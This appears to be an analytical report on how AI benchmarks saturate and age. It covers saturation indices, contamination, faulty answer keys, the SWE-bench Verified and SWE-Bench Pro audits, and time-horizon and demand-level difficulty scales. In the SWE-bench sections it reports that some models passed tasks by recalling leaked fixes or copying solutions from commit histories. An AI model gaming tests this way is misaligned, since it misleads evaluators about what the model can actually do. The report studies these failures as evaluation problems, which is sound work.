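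A benchmark's popularity mattered little apart from its age. Heavily cited benchmarks had higher indices on average, but they were also older. After the researchers controlled for age, the index's correlation with citations was 0.22 and not significant, and its correlation with appearances in developers' reports was 0.05.

### Why the number of items affects the result so much

The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated is partly a product of the formula, which gives a longer test a lower saturation index even when the scores are the same. If the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 88%, the index is 0.91 on a test with 100 items, 0.75 with 1,000 and 0.41 with 10,000. Longer tests do measure more precisely, but the regression is not independent evidence of this, because the formula already takes test length into account.

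How strongly the formula discounts large tests also affects the results. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of n with n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, 48.3% did. The figure of 29 saturated benchmarks therefore depends heavily on these two choices, neither of which follows from the definition of saturation.

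A test can have fewer effective items than it contains, because answers to questions about the same passage are often not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for these groups, and lists QuAC, RACE and SQuAD among the benchmarks that need them. But counting 1,000 items as 32 would be correct only if the items came in groups of about 32 and each model got all the items in a group right or all of them wrong. Most benchmarks probably have far less dependence than that.

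Leaderboards also contain errors that do not shrink as tests grow. Two leaderboards may use different prompts or scoring rules for the same benchmark, and many are out of date. Using the square root of n accounts for some of this uncertainty, but only crudely, because a two-point difference caused by a prompt would be as large on 10,000 items as on 100.

The discount leads to some odd classifications. Akhtar and colleagues treat models as statistically similar when their gap is less than 1.96 standard errors, which means an index above about 0.02. By that rule, the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam are indistinguishable, since R is 1.23, yet the paper describes the benchmark as having strong discriminative power. It also describes the 6.7-point gap on TruthfulQA as larger than the evaluation uncertainty, although its own standard error is 8.6 points. Both descriptions are more plausible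 than the discounted standard errors. When the formula includes all the items, the gap is 8.7 standard errors on Humanity's Last Exam and 4.2 on TruthfulQA.

Using the full number of items would cause a different problem, because the best and fifth-best models are picked by their scores rather than chosen in advance. Suppose a leaderboard consists of five equally able models whose scores differ only through independent sampling errors. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 1.6 times the standard error of a difference between two models. An R of this size gives an index of about 0.07, which would count as low saturation even though the models are equally able. The square-root rule hides this problem by making R smaller, but the right correction depends on the number of models, not the number of items.

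### Models that fail the same items

The formula also treats the errors in two models' scores as independent, although the models answered the same items. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores suffer, and much of that shared bad luck cancels when an evaluator subtracts one from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard correction:

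Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are the two models' results on an item, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If their results always matched, the variance of the difference would be zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* predicts positive correlations even between unrelated models, so it calls the gain in precision from paired comparisons "free".

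In the 1,000-item example, the model that scores 92% fails 80 items and the model that scores 88% fails 120. If their failures were independent, both models would fail about 10 of the same items. The table shows how the standard error, calculated with the full number of items, changes as the models share more failures.

| Items that both models fail | Items that only one model fails | Standard error of the gap, in points | Gap in standard errors |
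|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | about 181 | 1.34 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 80 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.62 | 6.5 |

The gap between the two models is four points in every row. If the weaker model fails every item the stronger one fails, plus 40 more, that is much stronger evidence that they differ on this kind of question than the two percentages alone provide.

Pairing the two models' answers item by item would change the index even with the square-root rule. If the models shared 60 failures, the index would fall from 0.75 to 0.52, from high saturation to moderate. Akhtar and colleagues could not make this correction from leaderboard totals, which don't include answers to individual items. Their method would overstate saturation if models' results on those items were positively correlated, probably most on benchmarks where the remaining failures are concentrated in the same few items.

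### Which models are on the leaderboard

The result also depends on which five models lead. Suppose the top five score 92%, 91%, 90%, 89% and 88% on 1,000 items, so the index is 0.75. A new model then scores 97%. The top five now run from 97% to 89%, and the index drops to 0.20. A single release has moved the benchmark from high saturation to low. If four competitors soon match the new model at 97%, the index rises to 1. The index can fall and rise repeatedly while the best score never falls.

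Missing models have similar effects. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models have no developer-reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the benchmarks on which Indian models have their strongest results. Saturation is one likely reason, but the paper warns that developers may also omit a benchmark because of cost or how they want to present a model. A leaderboard built from developers' reports would then rank only the best models whose developers still report scores. Its saturation index could be low because those models' scores are well spread out, even if the benchmark can't distinguish the strongest models.

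Other studies define saturation by the scores of all the tested models instead of the top five. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated if more than half the models score above 80%. The task is to work out what a user wants from a short request. On SNIPS, a set of such requests with only seven possible answers, 32 of 41 models scored above 80%. Even BLOOM-7B, which did very poorly on the other tests, scored 91.4%. On another dataset, Powerplay11, no model exceeded 53.7%. Adding enough weak models to the study would make SNIPS unsaturated by this rule, and testing only stronger ones could make other datasets saturated.

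*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of how model rankings agree across 56 benchmarks, excluded four benchmarks where the gap between the best model and the median one was below 0.05 on a normalized scale. This rule suits a study of rankings across a whole set of models, but it can miss benchmarks where only the top models have similar scores. If the five best models score between 91% and 92% on 1,000 items and the median model scores 60%, neither this rule nor the 80% rule would identify the benchmark as saturated. For these scores, Akhtar and colleagues' index would be about 0.98.

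## What else changes as a benchmark gets older?

Scores on an ageing benchmark can rise because models become more able. The items' response curves can also move, so that a model of the same ability has a different chance of solving an item than before. Curves move because items leak into training data, developers train models on similar tasks, facts go out of date, or scaffolds improve.

### Telling the two kinds of ageing apart

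Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, with difficulties of −2, 0 and 3, and every item has a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of 0 takes it, followed by two newer models. One has an ability of 1. The other also has an ability of 0, but it has memorized the answers to a random quarter of the items.

| | Original model | More able model | Model with memorized answers |
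|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 88.1% | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| Medium items | 50.0% | 73.1% | 62.5% |
| Hard items | 4.7% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Whole benchmark | 47.6% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| New items of the same difficulties | 47.6% | 60.1% | 47.6% |

The two newer models have almost the same total score. Memorization helps most on hard items, where the original model failed most, and doesn't help on new items. Cacioli similarly points out that a two-point gain after a model update could come from a small improvement on every item, a large improvement on a few items, or a mixture of gains and losses.

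Other changes to the curves leave different traces:

| What changes | Easy items | Hard items | Newly written items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models become more able | Little change, because scores are near the ceiling | Scores rise as ability approaches the items' difficulty | The same rise as on old items of equal difficulty |
| Items leak | Little change | Scores can jump further than ability predicts | No rise if models only memorized answers |
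| Developers train toward the format | Little change | Scores may rise | A rise in the same format, but not on other tests of the skill |
| Facts go out of date | Scores fall, most of all for models with current knowledge | Scores fall in the same way | No fall if the answer key is current |
| Scaffolds improve | Little change | Scores rise where tools or repeated attempts help | The same rise, which disappears when old and new models share a scaffold |

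New items are a fair comparison only if they are as hard as the old ones. An evaluator can check this by giving both sets to models trained before the original benchmark came out. Even then, new items in the old format can't reveal training toward that format, because such training makes both sets easier. Detecting it requires a different test of the same skill.

### How researchers look for leaked items

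Contamination means that a model's training data include benchmark items or close variants of them. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorization, where a model has stored an item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. A model can memorize items without exploiting them, so proof of memorization doesn't show how much contamination has raised a score.

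There are several ways to look for contamination:

- Text searches look for strings of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. They require access to the data, and they miss paraphrases, which can still raise scores.
- Recall tests ask the model to reproduce an item, or check whether it gives the correct continuation an unusually high probability.
- Order tests compare how probable the model finds the items in their published order and in shuffled orders. A preference for the published order is strong statistical evidence that the model has seen the file, but the test misses items that the model saw one at a time.
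- Accuracy comparisons set items that appear online against those that don't, or original items against paraphrases. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses both comparisons.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. It classifies regularly refreshed benchmarks as a way to prevent contamination rather than detect it.

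Comparing models' accuracy on items that are online with their accuracy on other items can be misleading. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and tested ten models on them. On MMLU, the models averaged 85% on items that the search found and 75% on the rest. But they did better on the online items in only four of the 12 benchmarks, and removing those items didn't change the ranking of the models. The search also missed many items that human annotators found online, which would make any real difference look smaller. Online items may also differ from the rest in other ways, since many come from student exams that flashcard and tutoring sites have copied.

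### Training on problems that resemble the test

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied "semantic duplicates", which are training problems worded differently from a benchmark item but with essentially the same solution. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering all its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each benchmark item, and a language model judged which were duplicates.

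They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a set from Codeforces. Developers' standard filters together removed only 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Finding duplicates of every MBPP problem is less alarming than it sounds, because the set includes tasks as common as flattening a nested list, which any large collection of Python code is likely to contain.

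To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's items. They then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark from a similar field. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories.

| Training material | Half used for training | Other half | Control benchmark |
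|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of MuSR items | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| Semantic duplicates of MuSR items | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| Exact copies of MBPP items | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| Semantic duplicates of MBPP items | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP items raised scores a lot on those items but little elsewhere, as expected from memorization. On MuSR, the model seems to have learned the format, because scores rose just as much on items it had not trained on, while the control score stayed flat. However, Olmo 3 scored only 28% on that control, where guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items also raised the control score, so the model probably learned some programming that was useful beyond the benchmark. On ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped or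 lowered scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and they added duplicates of half the MuSR items to three models' fine-tuning data at that rate for each item. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models fine-tuned on clean data. The rate was realistic for each item but perhaps not for the whole benchmark, because duplicating 125 items made MuSR 5% of the training examples. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because the clean model's score fell during training.

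### Looking for contamination without the training data

Most leading developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to rely on scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared models' results on two mathematics benchmarks, the older MATH-500 and the AIME 2025 contest. They fitted this equation:

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × new

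Here "new" is 1 for models released after the contest on 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. Any of the models could have trained on MATH-500, but only the newer ones could have trained on the contest problems. If contamination inflated the newer models' contest scores, those scores should be higher than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make γ positive. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

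The test would miss contamination that raised newer models' scores on both benchmarks. A positive γ could also mean that newer models really had improved more on hard problems, as they seem to have done on LiveCodeBench. MATH-500 also measures the strongest models poorly because it is saturated. A difference of five items out of 500, from 98.2% to 99.2%, amounts to 0.8 logits.

The same study found that small models have improved more on reasoning than on knowledge. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the best 2% of open models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard math problems, between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. They conclude that small models can nearly reach the top scores in math, while larger models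 keep their advantage in knowledge.

Part of this contrast arises because mathematics scores are closer to 100%, which leaves less room for improvement. In their fitted model, the effect of size among the latest models is larger in mathematics (0.76 logits per unit of log size) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). But if the logarithm is natural, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model would add fewer percentage points in mathematics, raising the attainable score from 94% to about 96%, compared with 52% to about 60% on MMLU-Pro.

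Among models pretrained with similar computing power, attainable scores in mathematics kept rising from one period to the next, while those on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, were stable. More computing power alone therefore doesn't explain the rise in mathematics. Better training in reasoning could explain it, and so could training on problems that resemble the test.

### Wrong and outdated answers

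Errors in the answer key keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%, and they account for a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. If the key is wrong for 5% of items, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. A model that solves 60% of the items with a correct key scores 57%, and key errors account for 12% of its apparent failures. A model that solves 98% of those items scores 93%, and key errors account for 72% of its apparent failures.

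The errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 5% of the items have wrong keys. Model A solves 99% of the sound items and never matches a wrong key, while model B solves 97% and matches 40% of the wrong keys. B then scores 94.2% and A scores 94.1%. When scores were far apart, the same faulty items would rarely have changed the order.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used response curves to find such errors. Their curves have a fourth parameter, d, for the chance that an extremely able model gives the answer in the key. For each item, they compared how well the curve fits when d is 1 and when it is 0. A better fit at 0 means that more able models are less likely to agree with the key. They applied this method to 114 models and about 19,000 items. Strong AI models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled, though this check could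 miss mistakes that such models share.

Mislabeled items can also reveal contamination, because a model that has learned the answer key will repeat the key's errors. One reward model, which rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not tell whether it had trained on the items or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

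Making a benchmark harder can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro added answer options that language models wrote to be wrong, but Balepur and colleagues found that some were correct. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The marked answer is "zero", but another option, "does not change", is also correct. Their AI judges flagged this kind of error in 22% of the MMLU-Pro items they checked and 10% of the MMLU items. The judges agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the increase from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is more reliable than either percentage.

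Other answers were right when the benchmark came out but became wrong later. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined time-sensitive questions in five factual benchmarks. SelfAware, for example, still lists China as the most populous country instead of India. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers, depending on the benchmark. Eight models were marked wrong for up-to-date answers on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

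These are shares of the time-sensitive questions, not of the whole benchmarks. The highest figure, for BoolQ, also needs caution because BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and an answer that is now false may still be correct according to the passage.

Older benchmarks may also seem worse partly because people have had longer to find their faults. In Akhtar and colleagues' collection, the 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated than the other 20, but they were 21 months older on average.

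### The case of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix faults in an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Hidden tests determine whether a model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark.

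It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
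- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

Models can exceed such a ceiling if they have memorized the original solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required an `edit_only` parameter that its description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

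OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. Its evidence shows that models had seen some tasks and that this sometimes helped, but not how much of the six-point rise came from exposure.

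In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Over eight months, leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

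A score of 80.3% is possible even if 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some broken tasks have tests that check too little. In the agents' audit, this was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and about 23% had other faults. Even if models solved every other task, they must have passed some of that 23% to reach 80.3%, by guessing, remembering or finding the hidden requirements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

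In October 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0*, which spreads leading models further apart than the previous version did. Six of them scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one. In November, Ganhotra (2026) argued in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, hidden test requirements and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

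### Can a correct score lose its value?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a score can become less informative even if nobody has made a mistake in computing it. In their model, a benchmark score s is a signal of a model's true quality q:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is systematic bias, for example from contamination, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its items separate the leading models. A lower B makes the noise larger. Validity is a weighted sum over the items, and each item contributes:

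φ(b − c) × (1 − z)

The function φ is largest when the item's difficulty b equals the capability c of the leading models. The term z, between 0 and 1, measures how much the item has leaked or how much developers have optimized for it. As c rises, the difficulty of old items is further below it, and B shrinks. Leaks shrink B further. The same score then becomes a weaker measure of quality.

The conclusion is sound for a benchmark that has become too easy, but the equation describes estimated ability better than it describes percentage scores. Near the ceiling, a percentage score becomes less noisy, so it loses information only because it barely rises with ability.

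The model also overestimates the benefit of adding items. In the model, doubling the number of similar items, with the same weight on each, doubles B and cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. If the items were independent, doubling their number would only halve the variance.

A benchmark does not always lose validity as models improve. If its items start out far too hard, B rises until the models' ability matches the items' difficulty, so a new benchmark can become more informative for years before it starts to decline.

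Contamination is more harmful than the term z implies. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a leak only makes an item less informative. But if the answers leaked to one AI model and not to others, the leak can widen the gap between them and make the benchmark look more discriminating. The bias term ξ could represent this, but the equations don't connect it to z. Esposito and Zhang also expect hard items to leak less than easy ones. The Codeforces data support this, since easier problems were more likely to have duplicates, but on SWE-bench Verified, some of the tasks that showed signs of leaked knowledge were almost impossible to solve without it.

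They predict that replacing worn-out items will become ever more expensive because they assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. This is plausible because few experts can write questions at the limit of the best models' abilities. But AI can reduce part of the cost. OpenAI found that agents could inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts at a previously impractical scale, although it still relied on engineers to check the results and called for experienced developers to write the next benchmarks.

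## Can difficulty be defined without testing AI models?

Researchers can define a task's difficulty without using any AI model's answers. They can measure how long the task takes people, rate the skills it demands, estimate what share of humanity could do it, or calculate how much searching it takes to find the answer. Difficulty defined this way stays the same when stronger models appear. But it depends on some other reference, such as a group of people or a particular language model, and only tests on AI models can show whether the tasks ranked as harder are also harder for AI.

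### Human working time

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. To find a task's length, METR pays people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They start each task without background, as a new hire would, so someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

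METR then fits a curve to each AI model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope of the curve. The formula has the same form as the 2PL, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, but the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the task. If a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, it completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. With the same horizon but a slope of 0.6, it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

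METR bases task difficulty on how long humans take, so it can fit each AI model separately, and adding a new model doesn't change the others' horizons. This avoids IRT's dependence on which models are tested.

The human times are rough, however. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single attempts take between about a third of and three times the task's true length. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The method also ignores failed attempts, so a task that one person in four completes in an hour has the same length as a task that everyone completes in an hour.

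A horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened its curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The estimated length of task that the model could complete 80% of the time nearly doubled, to over two hours.

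A scale in hours has no upper limit, but METR's benchmark still ran short of hard tasks, just as benchmarks scored in percentages do. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that few of its tasks were still beyond the newest models. By May, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

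### Does AI difficulty follow human time?

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, compared human time with difficulty estimated from AI models' answers. They fitted the 2PL to results from several benchmarks, including 170 METR tasks with known human times, and then fitted a straight line to those tasks:

ln(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a task about 2.26 times as long, so a one-minute task and an eight-hour task would be about 7.6 units apart.

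The line can also estimate human times for benchmarks that lack them. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time that the first person or team needed to solve the challenge. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates matched human time categories better than guesses by two leading language models did.

BRIDGE supports using human time as a measure of AI difficulty, but it does not define difficulty without AI. It estimates difficulty from model answers, so it has all the problems of calibration. Liu and colleagues therefore left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved. They also found that the time horizon doubles about every six months, which is close to METR's result. This is only partly the independent validation they describe, because METR's tasks and human times set the scale.

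A straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong over part of its range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing ln t in the formula with a curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. METR (2026) had suggested a curve of this kind but thought there were too few tasks to fit much more than the existing formula. Nguyen and Fithian eased that problem by using one curve for all the AI models.

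The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, then, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flexible curve predicted results on withheld tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the correction mainly affects how fast AI seems to have improved around the time of GPT-4.

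They also estimated each AI model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on its tasks well, but to be less reliable as a measure of how many minutes of human work that ability represents.

Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success at a given length is therefore an average across tasks, and a poor guide to whether the model will complete any particular one.

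It is also unclear why longer tasks are harder. One theory is that an AI agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake for every minute the work would take a human. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the horizon curve cannot confirm or rule out this theory. If β is below 1, the same curve can arise from a risk that rises, falls or stays constant during a task, depending on how much the tasks differ.

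Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models carried out a series of checkable steps. When Zhao doubled the number of steps in the instructions, accuracy fell even on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the longer prompt. A step's difficulty can therefore depend on the size of the task around it.

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI models when comparing different kinds of work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested AI agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered across several applications. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks, even though the earlier Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks.

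Within OSWorld 2.0, longer tasks were harder, as METR's approach would predict. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. But many tasks that are quick for people were still hard for the agents, which failed at least three-quarters of the shortest ones. This is partly because the scoring is strict. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. The agents also often lost track of constraints or missed information that arrived while they were working, which METR's self-contained tasks probably test less.

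### Rating what a task demands

The time people take to complete a task combines different kinds of difficulty into one number. Ten simple additions take longer than one, but they need no more mathematical skill. An agent that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) separates these reasons. Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each from 0 to 5+. Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which rates how unlikely a model is to have seen the task before, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Human time is therefore roughly one of 18 demands rather than the whole measure. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

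Each rubric describes every level and gives three examples of each. In one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings.

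The researchers plot a model's success rate against the demand level on each scale. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, as in IRT. If a model solves 90% of items at level 2, 65% at level 3 and 35% at level 4, its ability is about 3.5. The calculation uses only that model's answers, so the model's profile of 18 abilities doesn't change when the evaluator adds other models.

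The levels are also meant to correspond to how rare success is among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give ADeLe's original rule of thumb as:

L = log_B(√B / p)

Here L is the level, p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the base, set to 10 so that each additional level makes success ten times rarer. About 32% of people would solve an item at level 1, 3.2% at level 2 and 0.32% at level 3. This scale is an assumption built into the rubrics, and in their first version it had not been checked against a sample of the world's population.

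ADeLe's evidence that the scales suit AI is that they can be used to predict which items a model will solve. The researchers trained a separate program on a model's past results, then used it to predict from a new item's demand levels whether the model would solve it. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The method did better than predictions based on the items' text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

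An accuracy of 88% is hard to interpret on its own. If a model solves 80% of the items, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The comparison with other methods is therefore stronger evidence that the ratings contain useful information. The ratings may also explain why tests of the same skill disagree. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding.

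ADeLe's difficulty levels still depend on the people who chose the scales and wrote the rubrics, and on the language model that applies them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every list of capabilities is "culture-laden". A different rating model could assign different levels, so evaluators comparing results over several years have to keep both the rubrics and the ratings fixed. Atypicality is a special case, because a puzzle that was unusual when written becomes familiar once many websites have copied it.

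### The share of humanity that succeeds

Romero and colleagues try to replace ADeLe's assumed link to human success with an estimated one. They define the level as:

L = −log_B(p)

With B = 10, an item that everyone solves is at level 0, one that 10% of people solve is at level 1, and one that 1% solve is at level 2. The older rule puts the last item at 2.5. The half-level shift doesn't affect the distance between items, so the choice between the two formulas matters less than the estimate of p.

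This level is a transformed version of facility, with humanity as the tested population, so adding stronger AI models cannot change it. It can shift slowly as the population's education and age change, but humanity is a far steadier reference than the list of current AI models.

Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore start from groups that have taken them, such as 15-year-olds in the international PISA assessment, and ask a language model to estimate the success rate for the world's population. In one PISA item, students calculate a man's walking speed using a formula relating the length of his steps to the number he takes per minute. Of the students sampled, 19% solved it. The language model has to estimate how a randomly chosen person would do, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

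The researchers could test such estimates only where they knew the true success rate. They gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and asked them to estimate the rate for the whole sample. The table compares the results with those from using the subgroup's rate unchanged. ICAR is a public set of reasoning tests, and TIMSS is an international school assessment in mathematics and science.

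| Test and method | Average error, in points | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR, language models | 3.0 to 4.3 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| ICAR, subgroup rate unchanged | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS, language models | 12.1 to 16.4 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| TIMSS, subgroup rate unchanged | 12.9 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models reduced the error. On TIMSS, they ordered the items less accurately than no adjustment did, and only two of the five models reduced the average error. The correlation on TIMSS was about 0.59 for countries such as the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

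These results are a serious problem for a scale meant to represent everyone. The real task is also harder than the test, because it requires extrapolating from schoolchildren or volunteers to all of humanity, while the test only required extrapolating from part of a sample to the whole sample. Romero and colleagues expect better language models to close the gap. They may be right, but this would be hard to confirm without a representative human sample.

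They then used the estimated success rates to check ADeLe's levels. For each scale, they kept the items that scored at least as high on it as on any other scale, and fitted a line to the average difficulty at each level. The slope gives the base B, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. The last column below gives B³, the factor over three levels.

| Scale | Fitted base | Fall in human success from level 1 to level 4 |
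|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's assumption for every scale | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 5,100-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 4-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2-fold |

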